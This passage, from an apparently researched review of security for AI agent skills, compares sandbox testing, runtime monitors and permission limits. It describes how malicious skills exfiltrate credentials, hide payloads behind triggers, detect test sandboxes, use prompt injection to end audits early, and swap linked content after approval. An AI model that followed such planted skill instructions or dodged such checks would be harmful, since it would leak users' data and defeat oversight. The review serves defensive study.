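
The larger gain came from the sandbox record, which contains both the skill's behaviour and notes from Opus 4.8, which had read the skill and listed the steps it considered unsafe. The planner and evaluator used a different model, Qwen3.5 122B, so some of the gain may come from having another capable model read the skill rather than from running it. Asking Opus 4.8 to list the unsafe steps without a sandbox could have separated the two effects.

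The comparison with Cisco's scanner has a similar problem. With its language model turned on, the scanner caught 68 of the 80 malicious skills, as many as the full system, but it flagged 40 harmless skills while the full system flagged five. The scanner used Qwen3:8B, which has about a fifteenth as many parameters as the model that made the full system's decisions. The scanner also had no sandbox record or information from outside sources. Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't credit the result to their design alone.

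Their own agents flagged 21 harmless skills when given only the content, about halfway between 40 and five. They also caught fewer attacks. The choice of model may therefore explain much of the difference. When Guo and colleagues ran Cisco's scanner with GPT-5.4-mini, it flagged 36.6% of harmless skills, compared with 67% here, although the test sets differ.

### Following marked data

In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) let the agent carry out harmful steps but give it nothing real to steal. Their system, SkillDetonate, runs an ordinary coding agent in a sandbox and controls what the agent receives when it opens a file. If the agent or a script tries to read a login key, the system returns a unique marker, such as "#data1", instead of the key.

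Taint tracking normally stops at the language model, because it is hard to trace the words the model writes back to the words it read. The marker avoids this problem. The agent never sees the secret, so a later command that contains the marker must be using data from that file.

A script may compress or encrypt the data before sending it, which would make the marker unrecognisable. SkillDetonate therefore also monitors system calls and builds a graph of programs and files. Once a program has read a marked file, it treats everything that program writes afterwards as marked too. This rule may mark unrelated data, but it works regardless of how the script encodes the data.

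SkillDetonate judges a skill by checking these observations against two policies. One forbids sending marked data to any network address not on an approved list. The other forbids changing files outside approved folders or running programs from untrusted sources, which covers a fake prerequisite that installs malware. SkillDetonate also detects when a skill creates a new instruction file during the run, and has the agent follow it as if it had come with the package.

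The main test used 150 malicious and 50 harmless skills, each in its original form and two disguised forms. SkillDetonate caught 96.7% of the malicious versions and flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones. On another set of malicious skills, disguised with a different team's method, its average recall was 94.8%. The false-positive rate is based on three alarms among 150 versions of only 50 distinct harmless skills, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

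Removing the markers hardly changed recall but raised the false-positive rate from 2% to 16%. Without them, the system can detect that a skill opened a sensitive file and used the network, as many benign skills do, but not whether it sent the file's contents. For skills that unpack their real instructions during the run, recall fell from 95.3% to 30.0% when the system ignored newly created instruction files.

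On real malicious skills from MalSkillBench, recall averaged 87.3% over the three forms. The team used 622 of the 703 real samples and excluded the other 81 because it couldn't reproduce their harmful effects in a single Linux sandbox. If those 81 count as misses, recall is about 77%. A marketplace would have to count them, because it can't know in advance which skills will work in its sandbox. The paper also gives no false-positive rate for ordinary marketplace skills.

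The best argument for this approach is that disguising the samples had little effect on its detection rate. SkillDetonate's recall stayed between 83.8% and 90.5%, while a scanner that reads the files caught 98.6% of the real samples in their original form and about 10% of the disguised ones.

SkillDetonate still depends on someone deciding what counts as sensitive. It would easily detect the theft of a login key, but it could miss the PowerPoint skill's upload because the user's presentation might not be on the list of sensitive files.

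### Giving the payload something to find

A skill that steals cloud credentials may do nothing on a computer that has none. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) first checks the skill for behaviour that its advertised task doesn't need, then builds a simulated environment in which that behaviour could occur. For example, if a script looks for a certain credentials file, the system adds a fake one and monitors it.

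SkillSentry runs each test four times, covering every combination of the skill and the decoy being present or absent. This shows whether the skill caused an action, since an agent might open the same file without the skill. To count against the skill, the action must also have been completed and fall outside the advertised task. If the run never reaches the suspected behaviour, the verdict is "unresolved", which is more accurate than reporting a clean result.

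One test concerned oura-briefing, a skill described as deleting temporary files only after the user confirms. Another scanner accepted this description. SkillSentry put decoy files in the folder and gave no confirmation, but the skill deleted them. The files stayed in place when the agent did the same task without the skill. The description was false, though the cause could be careless programming rather than an attack.

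On MalSkillBench, SkillSentry had 94.7% recall and a 2.3% false-positive rate. Running the skills wasn't essential for a good result there, since Skill Vetter, which has an agent read the package, did slightly better in one configuration, with 98.7% recall and a 3.9% false-positive rate. But on another benchmark, the same configuration flagged 49.5% of the harmless skills, compared with 4.2% for SkillSentry.

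When the researchers removed the static analysis of the files that had guided the tests and ran the skills on general tasks, the share of malicious skills that SkillSentry caught fell from about 95% to 8% on one benchmark and 4% on MalSkillBench. It raised no false alarms, but it rarely did anything that would trigger a payload. Most of the recall figures in this experiment are multiples of 4%, which suggests a sample of only about 25 malicious skills per benchmark, but the drop is too large to be explained by a small sample.

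*Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) also designs the tasks and files for each skill. A skill that claims to organise files, for instance, gets a folder containing fake login details. The system caught 44 of 50 malicious skills and flagged four of 50 harmless ones. It gives separate verdicts for harmful actions that ran and those the agent blocked.

A skill called report-brief-sync falls into the second group. Its stated purpose is to summarise report notes, but a helper script pieces together the location of the agent's login details and prepares to send them to an outside server. The agent opened the script, saw this and refused to run it. Lan and Xiao reasonably count this as a detection, since the skill is malicious whether or not the agent is fooled. But the evidence came only from reading the script, and a less careful agent would have produced better evidence of what it does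 by running it.

### Paths that the run does not take

A sandbox can miss a malicious skill because the agent running it is cautious. In most of SkillDetonate's misses on real skills, the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't follow it, so there was no behaviour to observe. A user who later installs the skill may have a model that does follow the instruction. A sandbox that uses a safer model may therefore catch fewer attacks, unless it counts refusals as evidence, as Truong-Le's system and Runtime Skill Audit do.

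Most of the remaining misses happened because the skill needed something the sandbox lacked, such as an API key or a live server. An old attack looks harmless when its server is offline, but the attacker could bring the server back after the test. A few runs exceeded the 15-minute limit.

Repeating a run with different inputs helps only if one of them meets the condition that triggers the payload. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran each skill three to five times with varied inputs but still found dormant or incomplete code that showed no malicious behaviour. A trigger might depend on a date, a company's name or a file that builds up over several sessions, and there is no general way to guess it.

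A skill can also try to detect the sandbox. Ordinary malware has long checked for signs of a test machine and withheld its malicious behavior when it found them. Ji and colleagues point out that a skill can ask the agent to judge whether it is in a test, or use a prompt injection to make the agent stop early. More realistic sandboxes, with working fake services and varied files, are harder to detect, but a skill may still recognize them.

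For ordinary programs, analysts sometimes force execution down every branch, including those whose conditions aren't met. The number of paths multiplies quickly. *PyFEX* (2026), a system for analysing Python malware, gives the example of three checks with three possible outcomes each, which produce 3³ = 27 paths. It limits the number by merging paths when they reach the same later point in the program. The merged run may then combine values that could never occur together, such as signs of several operating systems.

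Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent that follows every instruction in a skill, including those an ordinary agent would refuse. Nobody seems to have tested one on skills yet. Prose instructions would also be harder to test fully than code, because a condition such as "if the user seems to be in a hurry" has no fixed set of outcomes to try.

### Running thousands of ordinary skills

Most sandbox studies pick out suspicious skills and run only those. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran all but three of 6,309 skills from ClawHub and skillsmp, without choosing them by risk. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran the skills and analysed the files of most of them. A different model, usually Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, judged the records of the runs.

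Analysing a skill's files and running it in a sandbox seldom identified the same threats. Of the 336 skills flagged, file analysis alone caught 292, the sandbox run alone caught 33, and both caught 11. The run added few partly because about a third of the threats were openly offensive tools, such as those for attacking other systems, which needn't do anything to their own user. Two of the three types of threat that the run reported were already known to cause false alarms, so some of the 33 are probably mistakes.

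Only three runs in the study produced what looked like an attempt to send out private data, but more skills may be able to do so. About half of the skills appeared able to run system commands, but the researchers saw only about one in twelve do so in its single session. They also found a family of skills with a set-up script that permanently changes the agent's configuration. The agent never ran the script because none of the skills' other files mentions it. A static scanner could easily find the script if it had a rule for it.

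Even an observed action may not be caused by the skill. For a smaller group of skills, the team also ran the agent without the skill, and the agent still used system commands every time. The main study had no such comparison, and the team tried to correct for the agent's usual activity by discarding anything that appeared in at least half of all runs. SkillSentry's paired runs are a better solution, but they require several runs per skill.

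Repeating the full scan on 89 skills gave the same verdict 84% of the time, and most of the changes were among skills close to a threshold. Metano Labs, the company behind the study, sells the scanner, although these results don't make its sandbox look good.

### Test sets that suit a sandbox

The laboratory scores look much better than the marketplace results, partly because of how researchers choose their samples. Guo and colleagues excluded from MalSkillBench the generated attacks that had no visible effect in their sandbox, which are the ones a sandbox detector would be most likely to miss. Any such detector therefore has an advantage on the generated part of the benchmark, which supplied samples for both SkillSentry and Truong-Le's system. SkillDetonate's 622 real samples went through a similar selection.

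The table shows what the reported rates would mean on a marketplace where 1% of skills are malicious.

| System | Test | Recall | False-positive rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 140 skills | 85% | 8.3% | 9% |
| Runtime Skill Audit | 100 skills | 88% | 8.0% | 10% |
| SkillSentry | MalSkillBench | 94.7% | 2.3% | 29% |
| SkillDetonate | 200 skills in three forms | 96.7% | 2.0% | 33% |

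These shares are well above the 4% for the most sensitive file scanner under the same assumption, but they are very uncertain. Truong-Le's system raised five false alarms among 60 harmless skills, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 18%. Some of the harmless labels are also doubtful, since 200 of the 300 harmless skills in that team's collection came from a public list that nobody had checked for security.

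None of the four tests shows how a sandbox would hold up against an attacker who could practise on it. Lan and Xiao had a program rewrite 20 malicious skills over several rounds, and their system still caught at least 19 each time. But the program chose its rewrites by how well they evaded static scanners, and got no feedback from the sandbox. An attacker with access to the sandbox would be more likely to work on triggers than on wording.

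### Time and cost

SkillDetonate takes about 153 seconds per skill. Testing the 66,157 skills that ClawHub had in April would take one sandbox 117 days, or a hundred sandboxes a little over a day. At 500 new skills a day, one sandbox could test each day's additions in about 21 hours, provided that each skill needs only one run.

SkillSentry took an average of 52 to 119 seconds per skill on its three benchmarks, but on the slowest benchmark it used almost 190,000 input tokens per skill, about 20 times as many as Cisco's scanner with a language model. Truong-Le's system allows up to five minutes for the sandbox, and the agents' discussion adds a median of 109 seconds. A marketplace could run any of these systems on new submissions. An individual user is less likely to wait several minutes before installing a skill, though companies have begun to sell sandbox testing as a service. *Permiso launches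 sandbox for AI agent skill security* (Salivio, 2026) describes one such product, launched in April.

A faster option is to run only the skills that a quick check finds suspicious. *LatentTriad* (2026) presents a detector that examines a model's internal activity as the model reads the task and the skill, before it acts. The smallest version takes less than 0.3 seconds. Such screening saves a lot of time, but the attacks it misses never reach the sandbox.

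A sandbox result also applies only to the version tested. The cloned Paperclip skills would have passed on the day they appeared, and the marketplace would have had to test them again after the attacker added the malicious guide.

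## What can be checked while the agent is working?

Scanners and sandbox tests check a skill before anyone installs it, but a lot can change afterwards. Defences that run during the task can compare what the agent does with what the user asked for. In one set of tests, three such defences cut the share of successful prompt injections from 41% to 3% or less, but with the strictest one, the agent also failed about a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The attacks in these tests were hidden in material such as emails and files, not in skills.

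### What can change after approval

A skill that refers the agent to a web page can change its behaviour without any edit to its own files. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company AIR got a harmless test skill past every scanner it tried and onto about 26,000 agents, then changed the skill's behaviour by editing a linked page. The 26,000 figure comes from AIR, which was launching its own marketplace at the time.

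Links in a skill can also become harmful without the skill's author intending it. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) describes web addresses used as placeholders in 349 skills and about 359,000 files on GitHub. The security company Manifold found that the addresses now redirected some visitors to scams. The redirects were cloaked to show different pages to different visitors, so a scanner that opened the link might find nothing wrong.

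The publisher, or whoever takes over the publisher's repository, can also change the skill itself. The company AIR says in *Plugin4Shell* that such takeovers affected 925 skills already in use and 134,000 agents. Red Hat (2026) warns that updates to Claude Code plug-ins are not verified. A user who reinstalls gets whatever the repository contains at that moment.

Version pinning should prevent this, because the marketplace records an exact identifier for the version it reviewed and the agent installs only that version. Red Hat's warning presumably applies to plug-ins from sources that don't pin versions. But in September 2026, AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI that let a plug-in's owner replace pinned code without any action by the user.

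Even an unchanged skill can behave differently on another user's agent. *CONTRA* (2026) used a language model to search for agent configurations under which ordinary public skills would do harm, and found at least one for 75.1% of the 473 skills tested. Testing a skill in one configuration therefore can't show that it is safe in all of them. The search looked for the worst case and used simulated tools, so the 75.1% is not an estimate of how many skills are dangerous for a typical user.

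### Harmless skills that do harm together

An agent may use several skills in one task, and when it uses one, the model also reads whatever earlier skills added to the context. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) finds that unmodified public skills that each pass a security check can produce malicious behaviour in combination.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) measured the difference in a sandbox. Attacks that relied on combining the skills' capabilities almost never worked with single skills, but succeeded more than 33% of the time with combinations. In a separate test of confusion over what the user had authorised, risky approvals rose from 15.7% to 27.0%. The starting rate suggests that approvals were already unreliable.

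An attacker can also design several skills that cause harm only when combined. Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 213 such cases in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*. The attacks succeeded 89.4% of the time on average, and four runtime defences missed an average of 88.5% of them. The researchers kept only cases that had worked during development, so a new attack of this kind would probably succeed less often. The attacker also needs to get all the skills onto the same agent, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

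### Tracing the cause of each action

Unlike a file scanner, a defence that runs during the task has access to the user's request, the actual tool calls and their results. *AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds a dependence graph from this evidence, much as a static scanner builds one for a program.

AgentArmor turns the user's request and every tool call, tool input and result into separate nodes. A language model then works out which earlier text led the agent to choose each tool and where each input came from. If a user asks the agent to send a reminder to everyone attending a meeting, the choice of the email tool depends on the user's request, while the recipients' addresses depend on the calendar entry the agent looked up.

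A tool can also have effects that its visible result doesn't show. For example, copying a code repository creates a folder on the computer. AgentArmor keeps a registry of such effects and adds them to the graph.

Each node has a level of confidentiality and a level of integrity, which can be low, medium or high. Integrity here means how far the system can trust the source. A node with several inputs takes the most cautious level of each, as in the static scanner SCS. For every edge from a node *u* to a node *v*, AgentArmor then requires

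conf(*u*) ≤ conf(*v*) and int(*u*) ≥ int(*v*).

The first condition keeps private data from going somewhere less private. The second keeps untrusted text from controlling an action that requires a trusted source. If a stranger's email contained instructions to forward a bank statement to an outside address, sending the statement would break the first condition, and letting the email influence which tool the agent chose would break the second. AgentArmor would stop the run before the agent sent anything.

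Wang and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in areas such as banking and travel, with injections in the material the agent reads. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 41% to 3%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 72% of its tasks with the defence and 73% without it.

AgentArmor is more disruptive during an attack, because it rejects the entire task and the user has to start again. Averaged across attack types, it also wrongly stopped 2% of harmless runs with GPT-4o and 8% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. In the team's timing test, it took about 21 seconds, mostly to build the graph.

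Most of the attacks that AgentArmor missed occurred when the user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the file contained the attacker's command. AgentArmor treated the command as part of the user's request. In the category where this happened most, it caught only 40% of successful attacks with GPT-4o. A setting that forbids the agent to take instructions from files caught more attacks but stopped more legitimate work.

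This is a serious problem for skills, since a user who installs one is asking the agent to follow its SKILL.md. If AgentArmor trusted that file, the integrity condition wouldn't stop the PowerPoint skill from running its backup script. The confidentiality condition could still stop it, but only if the system had marked the presentation as private and the server as less private, and AgentArmor knew that the script contacts a server. AgentArmor's record of the run includes the call to the script, but its design assumes that tools behave as described.

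### Rules that untrusted text cannot override

AgentArmor's two conditions are information-flow rules, which restrict where data can go and what it can influence. AgentArmor relies on a language model to infer the connections, and the model can get them wrong.

CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, relies less on this kind of inference. A model writes a program to carry out the user's request, and the system enforces rules on the data that passes through the program. An injection in a web page may still corrupt the information the agent retrieves, but it can't easily add a step such as a payment.

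Wang and colleagues compared AgentArmor with CaMeL and Progent. For each task, Progent generates a policy that restricts the tools an agent can use.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 73% |
| AgentArmor | 3% | 72% |
| Progent | 2% | 64% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 48% |

CaMeL got a perfect score but completed 25 percentage points fewer tasks than the undefended agent, a loss of about one in three. It also took about 47 seconds, more than twice as long as AgentArmor. People might accept this for an agent that makes bank transfers, but few would for routine office work. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to the overhead of generating code and to strict isolation, which makes it harder for the agent to adapt its plan to something it has just read.

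The comparison comes from AgentArmor's own developers and uses models from 2024 and 2025. A stronger model might complete more tasks under CaMeL's restrictions, and newer agents fall for fewer injections even without a defence. The order of the three in the table is therefore more informative than the exact figures.

### Stopping operations at the level of the computer

One call to a script can open files, start other programs and contact a server, but a record of tool calls may show none of these actions. *AgentSentinel* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence for computer-use agents, which can operate any program on a user's machine. The defence monitors the operating system as well as the agent.

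AgentSentinel records the processes, file operations and network connections that result from each tool call. When it detects a sensitive operation, it suspends the process and starts an audit. Fixed rules enforce general policies, and a language model assesses more complicated cases using the user's task and the events that led up to the operation. If the audit finds no problem, the process continues. Otherwise, AgentSentinel ends the process and adds a warning to the agent's context.

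A tool call *a* counts as safe only if every sensitive operation *e* that it produces is safe:

safe(*a*) = safe(*e*) for all *e* in *a*.

The backup script's connection to the server would be enough to stop the call, however ordinary the rest of the script looked. The auditor would have a fair chance of noticing the problem because it would have the user's request, which was only for a change to a slide. The problem would be harder to notice if the user had asked for a backup.

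In 60 attack scenarios, which covered more than planted text, attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against four undefended models. AgentSentinel stopped an average of 79.6% of attacks, so about one in five still got through. The 79.6% figure doesn't account for how much legitimate work the auditor interrupts, and an auditor can always stop more attacks if it also blocks more legitimate actions.

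Auditing also causes delays. Tools often have strict time limits, so a slow audit can make a harmless command fail. AgentSentinel limits the time for each audit and stores earlier decisions. It can treat an operation as safe in general, safe for the current task or safe the next time it occurs. Stored decisions save time but, like any other approval, they need care because a command that was safe when it was checked may fetch something different later.

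*AgentBouncer* (2026) applied system-call control to coding agents, which are a natural place for it because they run so many unfamiliar programs.

### Limiting the damage without detecting the attack

Some measures work even if nobody recognises the attack. The oldest is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. An agent formatting a document doesn't need the user's cloud credentials, and if it can't read them, an attacker can't use it to steal them.

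Progent is the best-tested version for agents. The hard part is predicting what a task will need. In the AgentDojo comparison, its policies reduced task completion by nine percentage points. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on another benchmark, where Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks but the agent completed only 69.2% of legitimate tasks.

Agent-Sentry derives its limits from records of the agent's earlier runs. It blocked 95–97% of attacks while preserving 89–97% of legitimate work. The system hadn't seen the test runs, but they came from the same benchmark, so results might be worse for an agent given a new kind of job. When the researchers fitted the limits to every run and tested on those same runs, the agent completed 99.8% of the legitimate tasks, which is closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of how it would do on new runs.

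**Network limits** would stop the PowerPoint skill's upload if the backup server wasn't on a list of approved addresses. They would also stop many fake prerequisites, since the agent couldn't download the program. Published tests seldom measure this protection separately, so the argument for it rests mostly on how the attacks work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of ClawHub skills fetched third-party content, which gives a rough estimate of the share a complete ban would affect. A list of approved addresses would break fewer skills, but an attacker could try to send data through a service on the list.

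There is better evidence for **read-only skill files**. *Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies skills whose scripts are harmless when published but whose instructions lead the agent to rewrite those scripts during the task. In the defence it describes, the operating system blocks any change to the skill's folder, and a second component blocks attempts to copy the code elsewhere.

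With one open-weight model, the attacks succeeded 41.6% of the time without the defence and never with it. All 300 harmless skills in the test still completed their tasks. This makes sense, because skills almost never need to rewrite themselves. Only one of the 300 had done so in an ordinary run, and of 15,067 skills with scripts, only 11 had instructions that required it. Eight of those 11 only needed to fill in the user's settings, which the user could supply in another way.

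Chen and colleagues also tried telling the agent in its system prompt not to modify skills, but 21.4% of attacks still succeeded. One of two prompt-injection detectors missed 85.8% of the malicious skills, and the other flagged 56.0% of the harmless ones. A simple file permission worked much better than the instruction or either detector.

The perfect score is partly due to how success was defined. An attack counted as successful only if the agent changed the skill's code and the changed code did harm, and the defence blocks that change. It would not stop the PowerPoint skill, whose published script already uploads the file, or instructions that get the agent to do harm with its own tools. Still, unlike most defences, it adds little overhead and breaks almost nothing.

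**Verified version pinning** adds a check to an ordinary pin. After downloading a plugin, the agent compares it with the version that the marketplace approved and refuses to install it if the two differ. AIR points out that a marketplace can't fully guarantee this, because the agent installs the plugin. Plugin4Shell is good evidence that the check is necessary, but nobody has measured how many attacks the check prevents. A pin also doesn't cover linked pages, and it delays security fixes until someone reviews the new version.

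### Asking the user

An agent can ask for confirmation before it sends a file, makes a payment or installs a program. This would help with skills that are carelessly written but not malicious, since most of those that Wen and colleagues labelled as risky had no confirmation step.

Asking the user to confirm an action works only if the user has enough information and is still paying attention. Cursor's confirmation window hid part of what the poisoned tool would send, and the PowerPoint skill's upload went through because the user had earlier chosen "don't ask again".

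Chen and colleagues write that Claude Code users choose between approving each file change and granting unrestricted write access, and that they often grant full access to avoid the interruptions. They give no figures, but the claim is plausible because most requests concern changes the user wants. Users who do approve each change are unlikely to examine one closely after approving dozens of harmless ones.

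The agent could ask the user less often if it could better tell which actions are unusual. With a dependence graph like AgentArmor's, for example, it could message a recipient the user named without asking, but ask first if the address came from a web page. The question could include that reason, which would help the user more than a bare request to run a command. A backup that sounds routine would still be hard to judge.

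### What marketplaces and agent makers have adopted

Marketplaces mostly rely on scanning. ClawHub's daily VirusTotal scans can catch a malicious update to a skill's files, or an old file once antivirus companies learn to recognise it. They are less useful when a linked page changes but the files don't. The skills.sh marketplace has three scanners, according to The Hacker News, and AIR's test skill passed them all.

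Tencent (2026) describes a later check, a plugin called Atuin that examines coding agents' choice of software packages before execution. The company's security researchers found that these choices can follow patterns that an attacker could exploit. Tencent distributes Atuin through the marketplace for its CodeBuddy coding agent, but users have to install it, so it protects only people who already know about the risk.

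Isolation varies between products, even those from the same company. Anthropic cuts off network access for skills on the Claude API but not in Claude Code. Red Hat says that Claude Code's plug-ins run outside any sandbox and inherit all of the user's permissions. It also says that malicious text in an otherwise legitimate skill is the only route of attack with no automated defence.

Vendors also responded unevenly to Plugin4Shell. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had released no fix for GitHub Copilot, and Google did not plan one for Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. Users of an unpatched agent can't rely on a pinned version, even if the marketplace reviewed it properly.
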